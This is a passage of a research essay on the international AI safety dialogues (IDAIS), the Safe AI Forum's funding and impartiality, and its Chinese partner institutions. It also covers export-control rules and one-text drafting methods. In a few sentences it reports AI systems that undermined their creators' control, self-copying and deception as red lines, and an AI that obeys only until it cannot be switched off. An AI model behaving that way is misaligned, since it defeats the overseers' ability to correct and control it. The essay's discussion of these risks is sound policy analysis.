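CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text of the first statement. The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted red lines, but left the Beijing meeting to define them.

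In Venice the participants turned to enforcement. Under the plan outlined in the organizers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a developer whose system passed certain capability thresholds would have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, for independent auditors to check. National authorities would also agree on how to report incidents and respond to emergencies. A Futurism article described these recommendations as welcome but the statement as rather vague about what the risks were and how they might arise.

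The Shanghai statement was more concrete about risk. It gave examples of existing AI systems that had undermined their creators' attempts to control them.

In London the subject changed from what AI might do by itself to how people might misuse it. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories expected that within a year people with minimal resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. They wanted leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models and companies to delay the release of dangerous ones. They also recommended mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Loss of control over AI appears only near the end, as one of the wider risks ahead.

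At the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai meetings, the scientists then presented their statement to influential people. In Beijing they met senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. In Venice their audience included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The dialogues are therefore partly a campaign, as the early Pugwash conferences were. Kelman, by contrast, never asked his weekend groups to reach an agreement or present one to ministers.

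### The Safe AI Forum

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk developed the first meeting with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does research on AI safety, and then founded the Forum, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. FAR.AI was the Forum's fiscal sponsor, so the Forum operated as a FAR.AI project until it had its own legal status. FAR.AI announced the separation in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), adding that the two teams would stay in close contact because of their "overlapping missions" and that its chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

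On its website, the Safe AI Forum describes its mission as global coordination that "minimizes extreme AI risks" and ensures that everyone shares the benefits of AI. It also does research and advises other nonprofits aligned with this mission.

The Forum takes no money from companies that develop AI. Its largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, which has long been one of the main funders of work on AI risk. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists two grants to the Forum, totaling $1,167,513, under potential risks from advanced AI. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. About 72 percent of this published money came through Open Philanthropy, though the Forum may have other donors who do not publish their grants.

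Before starting the Forum, Heide studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, according to the profile *Fynn Heide*. Heide had also worked at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank that Beijing sanctioned in 2021. The profile *Saad Siddiqui* lists a GovAI fellowship and a master's degree from Tsinghua for Siddiqui, a researcher at the Forum. McGurk came from industry instead, having led engineers at Meta and worked as a consultant at Deloitte, according to the profile *Conor McGurk*.

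The organizers sign the statements their meetings produce. The lists of signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include Heide and Gleave at each of the first four meetings. In Venice, Gleave and four of the Forum's staff signed, so organizers made up five of the 31 signatories. In Shanghai, three staff members signed. A facilitator in Burton's tradition would not have signed, because the conclusions were supposed to belong to the participants. Signing makes the staff's opinions plain, but it also gives them a stake in the wording.

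### Fairness between the countries

Heide helped write the guide for organizers of AI safety dialogues that was published on October 31, 2023, the same day as the first IDAIS statement. It is therefore good evidence of what the future head of the Forum considered a fair dialogue at the time. In it, Guest and colleagues want such events to be free of bias for or against the United States or China, and want people in both countries to see them that way. They also advise inviting people with diverse views of the other country, so that the participants are not all hawks or all doves.

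The Forum does fairly well by the measures that outsiders can check. Two of the four initiators work in Beijing. Two of the five meetings took place in China, two in England and one in Italy. Guest and colleagues had suggested neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, but alternating between the two sides is also a reasonable way to be fair.

The balance among signatories has improved too. Only four of the 19 people who signed near Oxford worked at Chinese institutions. IDAIS lists 13 Chinese participants out of 24 at the next meeting, in Beijing, then 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. The others came from several countries, including Canada, Britain and Singapore. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people from other countries but warn that this can make a dialogue feel skewed against China, because most countries with leading AI experts are American allies.

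The organizers have not published several other details that would help show whether they were impartial, including how long each side spoke, who proposed the agenda and whether either side could object to a guest. Their accounts also do not name the session chairs. Participants seem free to leave their names off a statement. The organizers list Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent people at the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted. Two of his researchers signed the statement, but his name is not on the published list. The organizers do not explain his absence from the list, which may have an ordinary institutional reason.

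### Fairness between views of AI risk

The guide's advice changes when the disagreement is about AI. Guest and colleagues suggest choosing participants who will engage constructively, such as people keen to work with others on AI safety. They want facilitators to keep discussion on safety concerns. They define non-partisan funders mainly as those without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish policy toward the other countries. A funder with strong opinions about AI risk would easily meet this definition. They recommend diverse opinions about China and the United States, but not about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

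One practical reason for this advice is that Guest and colleagues had repeatedly seen people react to warnings about powerful AI by wanting to build it sooner, and they worried that a dialogue could have the same effect. A meeting on a narrow topic also makes more progress, and people who think the topic is imaginary have little reason to attend.

But experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, the question on which the dialogues publish statements, while they agree that reactors can fail. An organizer can fairly invite only worried people to work on a problem, as long as nobody then treats their agreement as the view of scientists in general.

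The choice of topic can also favor one country. In an article on the first official talks of 2024, Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, observed that most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI than about existential risk. Neither the first IDAIS statement nor the London one mentions American controls on chip exports, which Chinese officials wanted to discuss in Geneva. Limiting discussion to safety excludes China's main complaint but no American demand that is as important. This fits Rouhana and Korper's warning that a chair can divide the time equally and still run the meeting on one side's agenda.

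### The case against the Forum's impartiality

A critic could argue from a hypothetical case. Suppose a country has 200 leading AI scientists, and 20 of them think AI might destroy humanity. A convener invites 12 of the 20, all 12 sign a statement about the danger, and the convener announces that the country's scientists are worried. Every signature is sincere and the statement may be true, but the convener would have had the same 12 signatures even if the other 180 scientists thought the danger was absurd. The Forum used the headline "Western and Chinese scientists" for its Venice statement, and most readers would take that to mean a broader group than the 31 people the organizers had chosen.

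The published lists suggest that skeptics are scarce. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio, who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, have signed several IDAIS statements. LeCun, who has often dismissed that fear, signed none of the first four, and the organizers have not published whether they invited him. Of the American companies that build the most powerful models, only Anthropic, which has always stressed AI risk, had an employee sign any of those four.

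The organizers brought in people from Chinese companies, including Zhipu AI and ByteDance in Beijing. But the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, knows of fewer Chinese than American company leaders who have warned of catastrophic risks, so the executives who signed may not be typical.

The Chinese government's priorities look different as well. After the Beijing meeting, the organizers reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that officials had "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement." According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese delegation went to the official talks in Geneva two months later mainly to get export controls lifted. These may have been different officials, and officials could support red lines while also wanting chips. Still, anyone who had relied on the organizers' report would have been badly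 prepared for Geneva. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, concludes that China still treats the safety of the most advanced AI as secondary to development and economic growth.

The critic's last point concerns money and careers. Open Philanthropy also gave $828,049 to IAPS, which published the 2023 guide. The convener, the written advice on how to convene and most of the known money therefore come from one community, whose members already believed that extreme AI risk was a priority. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy chose a guest or changed a sentence, but even without instructions, people who share assumptions may not think of someone who would have objected.

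### Replies to the critics

Defenders can point out that Yao and Zhang, both Chinese scientists, helped found the series, so the Forum did not simply recruit them to support a Western project. This is a strong reply to the charge of national bias, but it does little to answer the charge of selection, because the four initiators could come from rival sides and still share the same view of AI.

The Forum has also been open about its purpose. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to explain their motives for taking the role, because participants lose trust if they discover unexpected motives later. The Forum's stated mission shows that it isn't neutral on AI risk, so participants can allow for its views. Readers of the statements are less able to do so, because most will know the famous signatories but not the organizers.

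The best reply is that Chinese scientists worried about these dangers without the Forum's help. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. That July, three months before he attended the first dialogue, he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three other prominent scientists who often speak about such risks. One of them, Zhang Bo, is not on any of the first four lists of signatories.

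Official Chinese language has moved in the same direction. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements of this kind, including Zeng's. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In September the committee that sets China's AI safety standards wrote about AI that improves itself, disobeys or deceives people. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI and gathered statements that support cooperation, so its collection is selective in the same way as a guest list of worried scientists. But these two statements come from a head of state and a standards committee, not from people the Forum chose to invite.

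"Human control" may not mean the same thing in both countries. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, one contributor doubts that China's leaders are clearly concerned about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal seemed to use "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power. A scientist from Beijing and one from Berkeley could therefore both sign a statement about keeping AI under human control while thinking of different dangers. The Americans and Chinese in the military talks had the same trouble with "autonomous weapons".

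Finally, the London meeting dealt with a danger that both governments name. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned official talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. The chair's statement at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 called for cooperation against the misuse of AI by terrorists and transnational criminals, according to a commentary on the website of Tsinghua University's CISS. Skeptics who consider an AI takeover science fiction can still worry about a gang using AI to shut down a hospital.

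The move changed only the emphasis, since the first statement had already warned about terrorists and the Beijing red lines had covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It made the London statement easier for a wider group to accept, but it does not show that the Forum has begun to invite one. The signatories still named loss of control as a later danger.

### What participants and critics have said about the convener

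No participant seems to have published an assessment of whether the Forum ran the meetings fairly. No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on the Forum as an organizer. American critics have attacked other contacts of this kind, but none seems to have published criticism of the Forum's impartiality.

The clearest praise from a Chinese participant comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, who said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policy. But Zhang helped start the series, and his comment appeared in the organizers' own announcement. He also praised only the statements and did not discuss how the Forum chose the guests or ran the sessions.

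Behavior is somewhat better evidence than compliments. Chinese institutions have hosted the dialogue twice, and Yao has attended all five meetings. In March 2026 Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and other researchers, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Chinese institutions would probably not keep working with a convener they thought hostile to China. But this is weak evidence about scientists who care more about development than about extreme risk, because they may never have attended.

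Chinese hosts also have their own reasons to welcome famous scientists. Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, received Hinton and other experts during the 2025 dialogue. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) presents them as guests of the World AI Conference and reports that Chen encouraged them to work together through it. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* calls the dialogue's statement the "Shanghai Consensus" and quotes Yao on the city's advantages as a center for AI safety governance. Concordia AI, whose founder, Brian Tse, had signed the statement, also uses that name in its *Special Edition* on the conference. A city that wants to be known for AI governance can welcome such a meeting whether or not it considers the convener impartial.

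Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites the Beijing meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking while their governments compete. It also warns that scientific meetings are subject to political influence and that some scientists bring political bias to their work, but it does not apply this warning to the Forum.

The nearest American-style criticism concerns other talks, held privately in Geneva in 2023 between AI companies and Chinese experts. A commentary in Weekly Voice suggested that the American participants were naive because they had not acknowledged the Chinese Communist Party's abuses, and argued that the G7 countries should first agree on a common position. In April 2026 parts of the American media criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a public panel on AI risk with Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, both of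 whom have signed IDAIS statements. Critics of the panel would presumably object to the dialogues too, but a more impartial convener would not satisfy them, because they object to talking to China at all.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes a disagreement that matters more for the Forum. Members of the AI safety community and former officials who have negotiated with China expect very different things from talks. A former negotiator might tell the scientists which of their red lines China would never let foreigners inspect, a problem that people who already agree about the danger are likely to overlook.

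### When the convener says the other side is worried too

Each side can use these meetings to find out whether the other takes the danger seriously. Guest and colleagues hope that a public statement will show that experts in both countries are concerned, because otherwise each country may neglect safety, believing the other will too. The Forum therefore has a strong reason to report that Chinese scientists are worried, and an equally strong reason to tell Chinese scientists that Americans are too.

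Kydd's result about mediators who only want peace suggests a problem here, although he did not write about AI dialogues. Suppose an American participant thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain Chinese laboratory director is seriously worried about losing control of AI, and the convener says that the director is. If the convener would say this even if it were false, the American should stay at 50 percent. If the convener would admit 60 percent of the time that an unworried director was unworried, the American's estimate should rise to about 71 percent.

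Nothing suggests that the Forum's staff would lie about this, but the choice of guests can make even an honest report uninformative. If the organizers invite only worried scientists, they can truthfully tell the American that every Chinese guest is worried. That would be true whether 5 percent or 50 percent of China's AI scientists were worried.

The American can learn more from things the convener does not control. When participants question each other directly, a vague answer to a technical question is hard to hide. A public signature is also evidence. Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, directs the AI institute of a research academy under China's industry ministry, and someone in that position is unlikely to sign a statement about AI deceiving its makers if the ministry objects. Work that costs money is stronger evidence. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published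 a framework for managing extreme risks and tested Chinese and foreign models for them. A laboratory does not need to run such tests merely to please foreign guests, though they do not prove that China's leaders share the concern.

Participants may also want to know whether the other side would keep a promise, for example to delay a dangerous model. In Kydd's second model, a mediator can give a believable assurance only if it would rather have no deal than see one side cheat the other. A convener who fears extreme risk might or might not have that preference. One who thinks restraint by a single country makes the world safer will encourage the Americans to slow down even if China is likely to cheat, and the Americans should discount that advice. One who thinks a cheater would gain the lead and build something more dangerous has good reason to warn them. The Forum could help participants judge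 its advice by saying which of these it believes.

It could also report unwelcome facts. If the organizers published how many people had declined an invitation and why, or told both delegations that a group of officials had shown no interest in a red line, participants would have more reason to believe the next report of enthusiasm. Inviting a few scientists who doubt the danger, and printing their objections beside the statement, would help in the same way. The statement might then have fewer signatures, but readers in Washington or Beijing could see which arguments had persuaded skeptics.

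## Chinese hosts and partners of the AI dialogues

The Safe AI Forum had Chinese partner institutions for only two of its five dialogues, in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. Chinese scientists also attended dialogues in England and Italy, so a dialogue can attract them without a Chinese partner institution, at least when two of its founders work at Tsinghua. But they made up a much larger share of the people listed at the two meetings in China than at the first two abroad. The shorter journey probably explains some of the difference.

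### What a local partner can do

Since 2017, a foreign nonprofit without a registered office in mainland China has needed a Chinese partner even for a temporary activity there. The partner must obtain the approvals and notify the police at least 15 days ahead. Separate rules cover exchanges between academic institutions, and it is not public which rules applied to the Forum's meetings. In either case, a Chinese institution formally backs the meeting and is accountable for it afterwards.

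A Chinese partner can also help participants travel. Researchers at Chinese state institutions generally need their employer's permission for a work trip abroad, and a request is easier to approve if a known Chinese institution supports it. None of the five dialogues took place in the United States. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the country.

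Senior people accept invitations more readily from someone with standing in their own country. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains that academics are a main channel for policy ideas in China and that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. President Xi has sent a public letter of praise to Andrew Yao, one of the dialogues' founders. A laboratory director in Beijing would find an invitation from Yao harder to ignore than one from an American nonprofit founded in 2023.

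Hosts can also give participants access to officials. Concordia AI reports that Geoffrey Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology during the 2025 World AI Conference, which followed the Shanghai dialogue. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12* reports that Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on March 13, 2024, two days after the dialogue BAAI co-hosted. He discussed AI's importance to the economy and also visited the internet company Baidu, so the timing may be a coincidence. The visit shows how close BAAI was to China's leaders, but not that the scientists' statement reached them.

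This access has limits. Sheehan finds in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the people best placed to engage with Americans often lack real power, and that powerful people often don't have the experience or inclination to engage. The Cyberspace Administration of China, for example, has written most of the country's binding AI rules but deals mainly with domestic matters, and none of the dialogues' co-hosts is part of it.

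### What the partner may want in return

No co-host seems to have published its conditions for taking part in the dialogues, but Chinese experts have described what they want from talks with Americans. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes three principles from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University: exchanges should be reciprocal, they should stick to high-risk issues, and the Global South should have a place in AI governance. Cai also objects to risk reviews that the United States defines alone, and to using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.

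Cai was writing about official talks, but a co-convener with these views might ask for equal attention to American laboratories, or for a closing text that mentions developing countries. A Western organizer could accept both requests without giving up much. A veto over guests would be harder to accept, as would a demand to leave out a subject that the foreign participants had come to discuss. A host in Beijing would probably find it impossible to hold sessions on censorship or Taiwan, and very difficult to hold one on the Chinese military's use of AI.

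The host may also have a different idea of safety. Elmgren and Guest (2024) found in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that FlagEval, BAAI's system for testing AI models, checks for content that is "harmful to the national image" or "maliciously slanders the CCP". In October 2024 it had no tests for whether a model could escape human control. Yet the red lines agreed at the Beijing dialogue covered self-copying and deception but not slander of the party. Either BAAI never tried to add its political categories, or someone persuaded it to leave them out.

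### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

BAAI was founded in November 2018. An early program offered more than 500,000 yuan (then about $74,800) each to 100 scientists a year to serve Beijing's AI development, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). BAAI calls itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, while Elmgren and Guest describe it as government-backed. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a state-backed institute can register in China as a private nonprofit.

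According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the Forum and BAAI held the 2024 dialogue at a Beijing hotel, and BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, and his successor, Huang Tiejun, both took part. Huang had come to his concern independently of the Forum, and in 2021 he co-wrote a paper warning that a very capable AI might obey people only until they could no longer switch it off. BAAI also runs one of China's main AI conferences, which held forums on AI safety in 2023 and 2024 with Chinese and foreign speakers.

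On March 25, 2025, a year after the dialogue, the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI of acquiring or trying to acquire American products to support China's military modernization, and of developing large AI models and chips for defense purposes. The notice does not describe the evidence.

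BAAI asked Washington to reverse its decision to put the academy on the Entity List. It said in its defense that its research was public and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Both claims could be true of an institute that also did military work. A Western convener should expect a partner to cite the dialogue in its defense, since a joint meeting with famous scientists is useful evidence of good intentions.

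### What the Entity List allows

Americans may still meet people from BAAI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, allow dealings with listed organizations but treat every transaction as a "Red Flag" that calls for caution. Supplying BAAI with anything covered by American export rules requires a license, which officials will presume they should refuse.

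The export rules cover some information as well as goods. They exempt published information, including anything distributed without limit at a conference that the interested public can attend, according to the text reproduced by LegalFix. A closed workshop does not meet that test. Participants can still discuss policy or public papers, but an engineer who explains an unpublished technique might be exporting controlled technology. Attending "in a personal capacity" does not avoid the restrictions, which also apply to a listed organization's employees.

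For an American organizer dealing with BAAI, the rules work out roughly like this:

| What the organizer wants to do | What the rules mean |
|---|---|
| Invite BAAI's chairman to discuss red lines | Allowed, with caution |
| Pay BAAI a share of the hotel bill | Not forbidden in itself, unless the money supports an illegal export |
| Discuss a published paper | Allowed |
| Show BAAI's engineers unpublished source code | May need a license |
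| Do research together and publish all of it | The results are exempt if the work is fundamental research, but the data that goes in may not be |
| Leave American computers behind as a gift | Needs a license, which officials would probably refuse |

American universities can be stricter than this. Harvard University's *FAQs for Program and Event Screening* (2025) require checks on outside hosts, sponsors and funders, even when no money changes hands. Harvard generally does not check who attends an in-person event on its own campus, but it does check guests at a closed event abroad. A meeting in Singapore may therefore take more paperwork, even if it is fairer to the two countries. Under Stony Brook University's *Conferences, Meetings, Seminars ("Events")*, every closed event goes to the university's export control staff.

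The Pentagon has a separate list of companies that it says support China's military. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list* (Stan, 2026) reports that the list grew to 188 names in June 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba among the additions. The list mainly affects defense contracts, but a cautious donor may not want to pay for a meeting with people from listed companies. Organizers may therefore find it awkward to invite the companies most worth including, such as Alibaba, which has signed China's voluntary AI safety commitments.

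BAAI did not co-host the Shanghai dialogue, which was held four months after BAAI was listed. The listing may have been the reason, but the Forum has used different partners for every meeting.

### The two Shanghai hosts

Yao leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which shares his given name. *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (Gu, 2025) lists it first among the 2025 organizers, ahead of the Safe AI Forum and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Shanghai's science and technology commission (STCSM) lists it as one of the city's "new-type R&D institutions", newer research bodies that often work closely with industry. Its partners include Huawei, Tencent and the state-owned China Telecom, and its work includes driver-assistance technology. According to another STCSM document, the city promises long-term funding to institutions of this type that take on strategic tasks, which may include Qi Zhi.

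Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019. Its listing does not extend to Qi Zhi, but an American partner's lawyers would want to know what Huawei and Qi Zhi are building together. Qi Zhi also could not act as an independent check on the convener, because Yao helped found the dialogues.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-funded institute announced in 2020, exists mainly to support China's AI industry. But Elmgren and Guest credit it with several safety tests, including one that checks whether a model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Concordia AI helped it write its 2025 framework for managing extreme risks. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's powerful economic planning agency, praised the laboratory's approach to safety in a speech at that year's World AI Conference. The laboratory can put the scientists' ideas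 into practice, which Qi Zhi's professors mostly cannot. But its managers depend on government money and have more to lose than the professors do if a joint statement includes an awkward sentence.

### How the same scientists built a national body

DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* lists all three co-hosts among the eight members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and US AI safety institutes.

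Singer and colleagues trace how it came about, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. Oliver Guest, one of the three, and Fynn Heide, who now runs the Forum, co-wrote the 2023 guide to AI dialogues, so the study is not entirely independent of the people involved in them.

According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese scientists first joined foreign colleagues in signing warnings about AI, including the first IDAIS statement in October 2023. Days later, Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at a summit that China attended. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. The next month the party leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute. That September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese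 Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations that named a network much like the eventual CnAISDA. CnAISDA appeared in Paris in February 2025, at an event that Qi Zhi co-hosted with a Tsinghua institute. Singer and colleagues credit Yao, Zeng, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying with building it.

Sheehan adds a less idealistic motive. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, and foreign contacts told China that it needed its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Worried scientists could then offer the government a way to qualify. Singer and colleagues likewise suspect that the government gave its support mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The dialogues may have helped by giving the scientists allies and experience, but the summit and the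 new network could explain the official support without them.

CnAISDA had little capacity of its own when the study appeared. It had no visible budget or staff, its website was only in English, and its phone number and address were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. In July 2025 the NDRC official publicly confirmed that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government." Sheehan heard that it sits under the NDRC but isn't formally part of the government.

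CnAISDA has not co-hosted an IDAIS meeting, though it ran a session on safety at the 2025 World AI Conference. It could give a foreign convener a single point of contact with eight institutions. One of them, BAAI, is on the US Entity List. Singer and colleagues warn that this could discourage contact with the others, although belonging to CnAISDA does not by itself subject them to the list's licensing rules.

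A semi-official partner also uses semi-official language. The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris treats the United Nations as the central platform for consultation. Its English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten humanity, while the Chinese version calls only for early warnings. CnAISDA's own name lists safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

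### Concordia AI

Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise and says no government funds it. Its leaders told the Carnegie Council that Chinese experts followed European law and OpenAI's research daily, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about work in China. Concordia tries to inform those counterparts through English-language reports and newsletters.

Concordia also convenes meetings. At the 2025 conference, it held a workshop under the Chatham House Rule on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, together with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centers, including CISS. When each side has several hosts, no single institution supplies all the Chinese guests.

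Concordia is more useful as a guide and translator than as a way to reach ministers, though it has worked with a state think tank to collect good safety practices. It is also one of the main English-language sources on events it helps organize, so readers need a second source.

### When the money comes from the Chinese side

The Grandview Institute, a Beijing think tank, and Inter Mediate, a British organization that mediates in international crises, organized the Third U.S.–China Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue in Beijing on December 16 and 17, 2025. The China-United States Exchange Foundation, a Hong Kong body founded by Tung Chee-hwa, the city's first chief executive, supported it. Critics of AI dialogues usually ask about Western money, but the same question applies to this dialogue's backing.

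The foundation's own notice, CUSEF (2025), is the main account. The experts discussed nuclear deterrence, the effect of AI on nuclear security, and how to prevent crises. The notice names four Americans who had held very senior posts, including Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former chief arms control official. One of the Chinese experts came from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The academy has been on the Entity List since 1997, but the listing does not stop former American officials from talking to its experts.

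James Chau, the foundation's president, moderated several of the panels, so a supporter of the event helped run the discussions directly. Open Philanthropy and the Safe AI Forum are not known to have played a similar role. Even Cyrus Eaton does not seem to have steered the Pugwash sessions.

In 2018 the University of Texas at Austin turned down funding from the foundation after Senator Ted Cruz warned that it could spread Chinese propaganda. Inter Mediate has a tie to the British government through its founder, Jonathan Powell, who left in 2024 to become national security adviser. A suspicious Chinese participant could object to that tie as easily as an American could object to the foundation.

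The published conclusions show no clear sign of bias. The experts supported continued dialogue and named peaceful nuclear energy, non-proliferation and nuclear terrorism as possible areas for cooperation. They also raised the possibility of talks among all five recognized nuclear powers, which would suit China better than two-sided talks about the size of its growing arsenal. But many Americans also favor five-power talks, and the notice doesn't mention China's arsenal or American missile defenses, so each side could complain about an omission.

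The foundation should face the same questions as Open Philanthropy about how much it paid and whether it had a say over the guests or the agenda. It should also explain why its president was chairing when a professional mediator was available. A panel run by Inter Mediate would have been much easier to defend.

### Balance or constraint

A Chinese co-convener could make a Western organizer's meeting fairer or limit what Chinese participants say. The statements from Beijing and Shanghai are no milder than the others, which suggests that hosts did not make scientists play down the danger from AI. Yao told the official 2024 conference in Shanghai that "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing about advanced AI.

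Discussion is more likely to be constrained on subjects where China has a position to defend. When CnAISDA launched, Fu Ying publicly disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about open-source AI, which many Chinese companies release. Bengio had warned that it could lead to catastrophe, and Fu argued that openness makes problems easier to detect. Both signed the Shanghai statement five months later, and the three recommendations that Concordia AI lists from it do not mention open-source models. A host may have kept the subject out, or the participants may have left it out themselves because it would divide them.

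Chinese scientists would face most of the same pressure without a Chinese co-convener. According to Tsinghua University, the London meeting had no Chinese host, but Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang still returned to the same employer and were subject to the same laws. Dropping the Chinese partner therefore relieves little of the pressure, and it gives a Western organizer more control over the guest list. Co-conveners probably do more good than harm as a remedy for national bias, especially if Chinese participants can also send agenda items directly to the facilitator.

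The Chinese hosts and partners do much less to broaden the range of views about AI. Yao and BAAI's leaders were already worried about extreme risks, so their institutions are likely to suggest people who share that worry. One member of CnAISDA, the China Center for Information Industry Development, might suggest people with other views. It is a body under the industry ministry, and Singer and colleagues think it may be there to speak for development against the safety specialists. An organizer who wanted to hear the case for development could ask the center for names, but lawyers would need to see the guest list first because part of the center's work serves the military industry.

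## Closing documents and who writes them

Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio both signed the Shanghai statement despite their public dispute over open-source AI. The organizers have not said who wrote it. Most outsiders know a dialogue only through its closing document, so whoever drafts it has a large say in which of the group's opinions are taken as its conclusions.

### One draft and many critics

Roger Fisher, the Harvard lawyer who sat on Burton's London panel, is known for a way of writing such a document that avoids a contest between two rival drafts. In the single-text procedure, only the third party writes:

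1. The third party asks each side what it needs and why, without inviting proposals.
2. The third party writes a rough draft and presents it as a draft, not as anyone's offer.
3. Each side explains where the draft fails to meet its needs. Nobody has to accept anything, and nobody else rewrites it.
4. The third party revises the text, shows it to both sides again, and repeats this as often as necessary.
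5. When the third party cannot improve the text any further, it asks both sides for a yes or a no.

*Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a short guide to the method, says that people criticize more willingly than they concede, and that their criticisms reveal what they care about. A delegation gives something up when it deletes a line from its own draft, but not when it criticizes a line in someone else's. The Center for Understanding in Conflict, which trains mediators, also prefers the mediator to write the draft, because a lawyer for one side can use the job to maneuver.

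The best-known use of the procedure came in September 1978 at Camp David, where President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin. According to The Harvard Crimson, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked Fisher before the summit how to resolve the dispute, and Fisher advised the negotiators to start with one conciliatory draft instead of two opposing ones.

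At Camp David, Sadat and Begin stopped speaking to each other within days, and Carter carried proposals between them, according to DocsTeach's *Jimmy Carter's Handwritten Notes*, from the US National Archives. Carter had Harold Saunders, the official who later ran unofficial dialogues, start drafting an American text to show first to Begin and then to Sadat, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*. *Getting to Yes*, which Fisher co-wrote, reports about 23 drafts before the two leaders signed on September 17.

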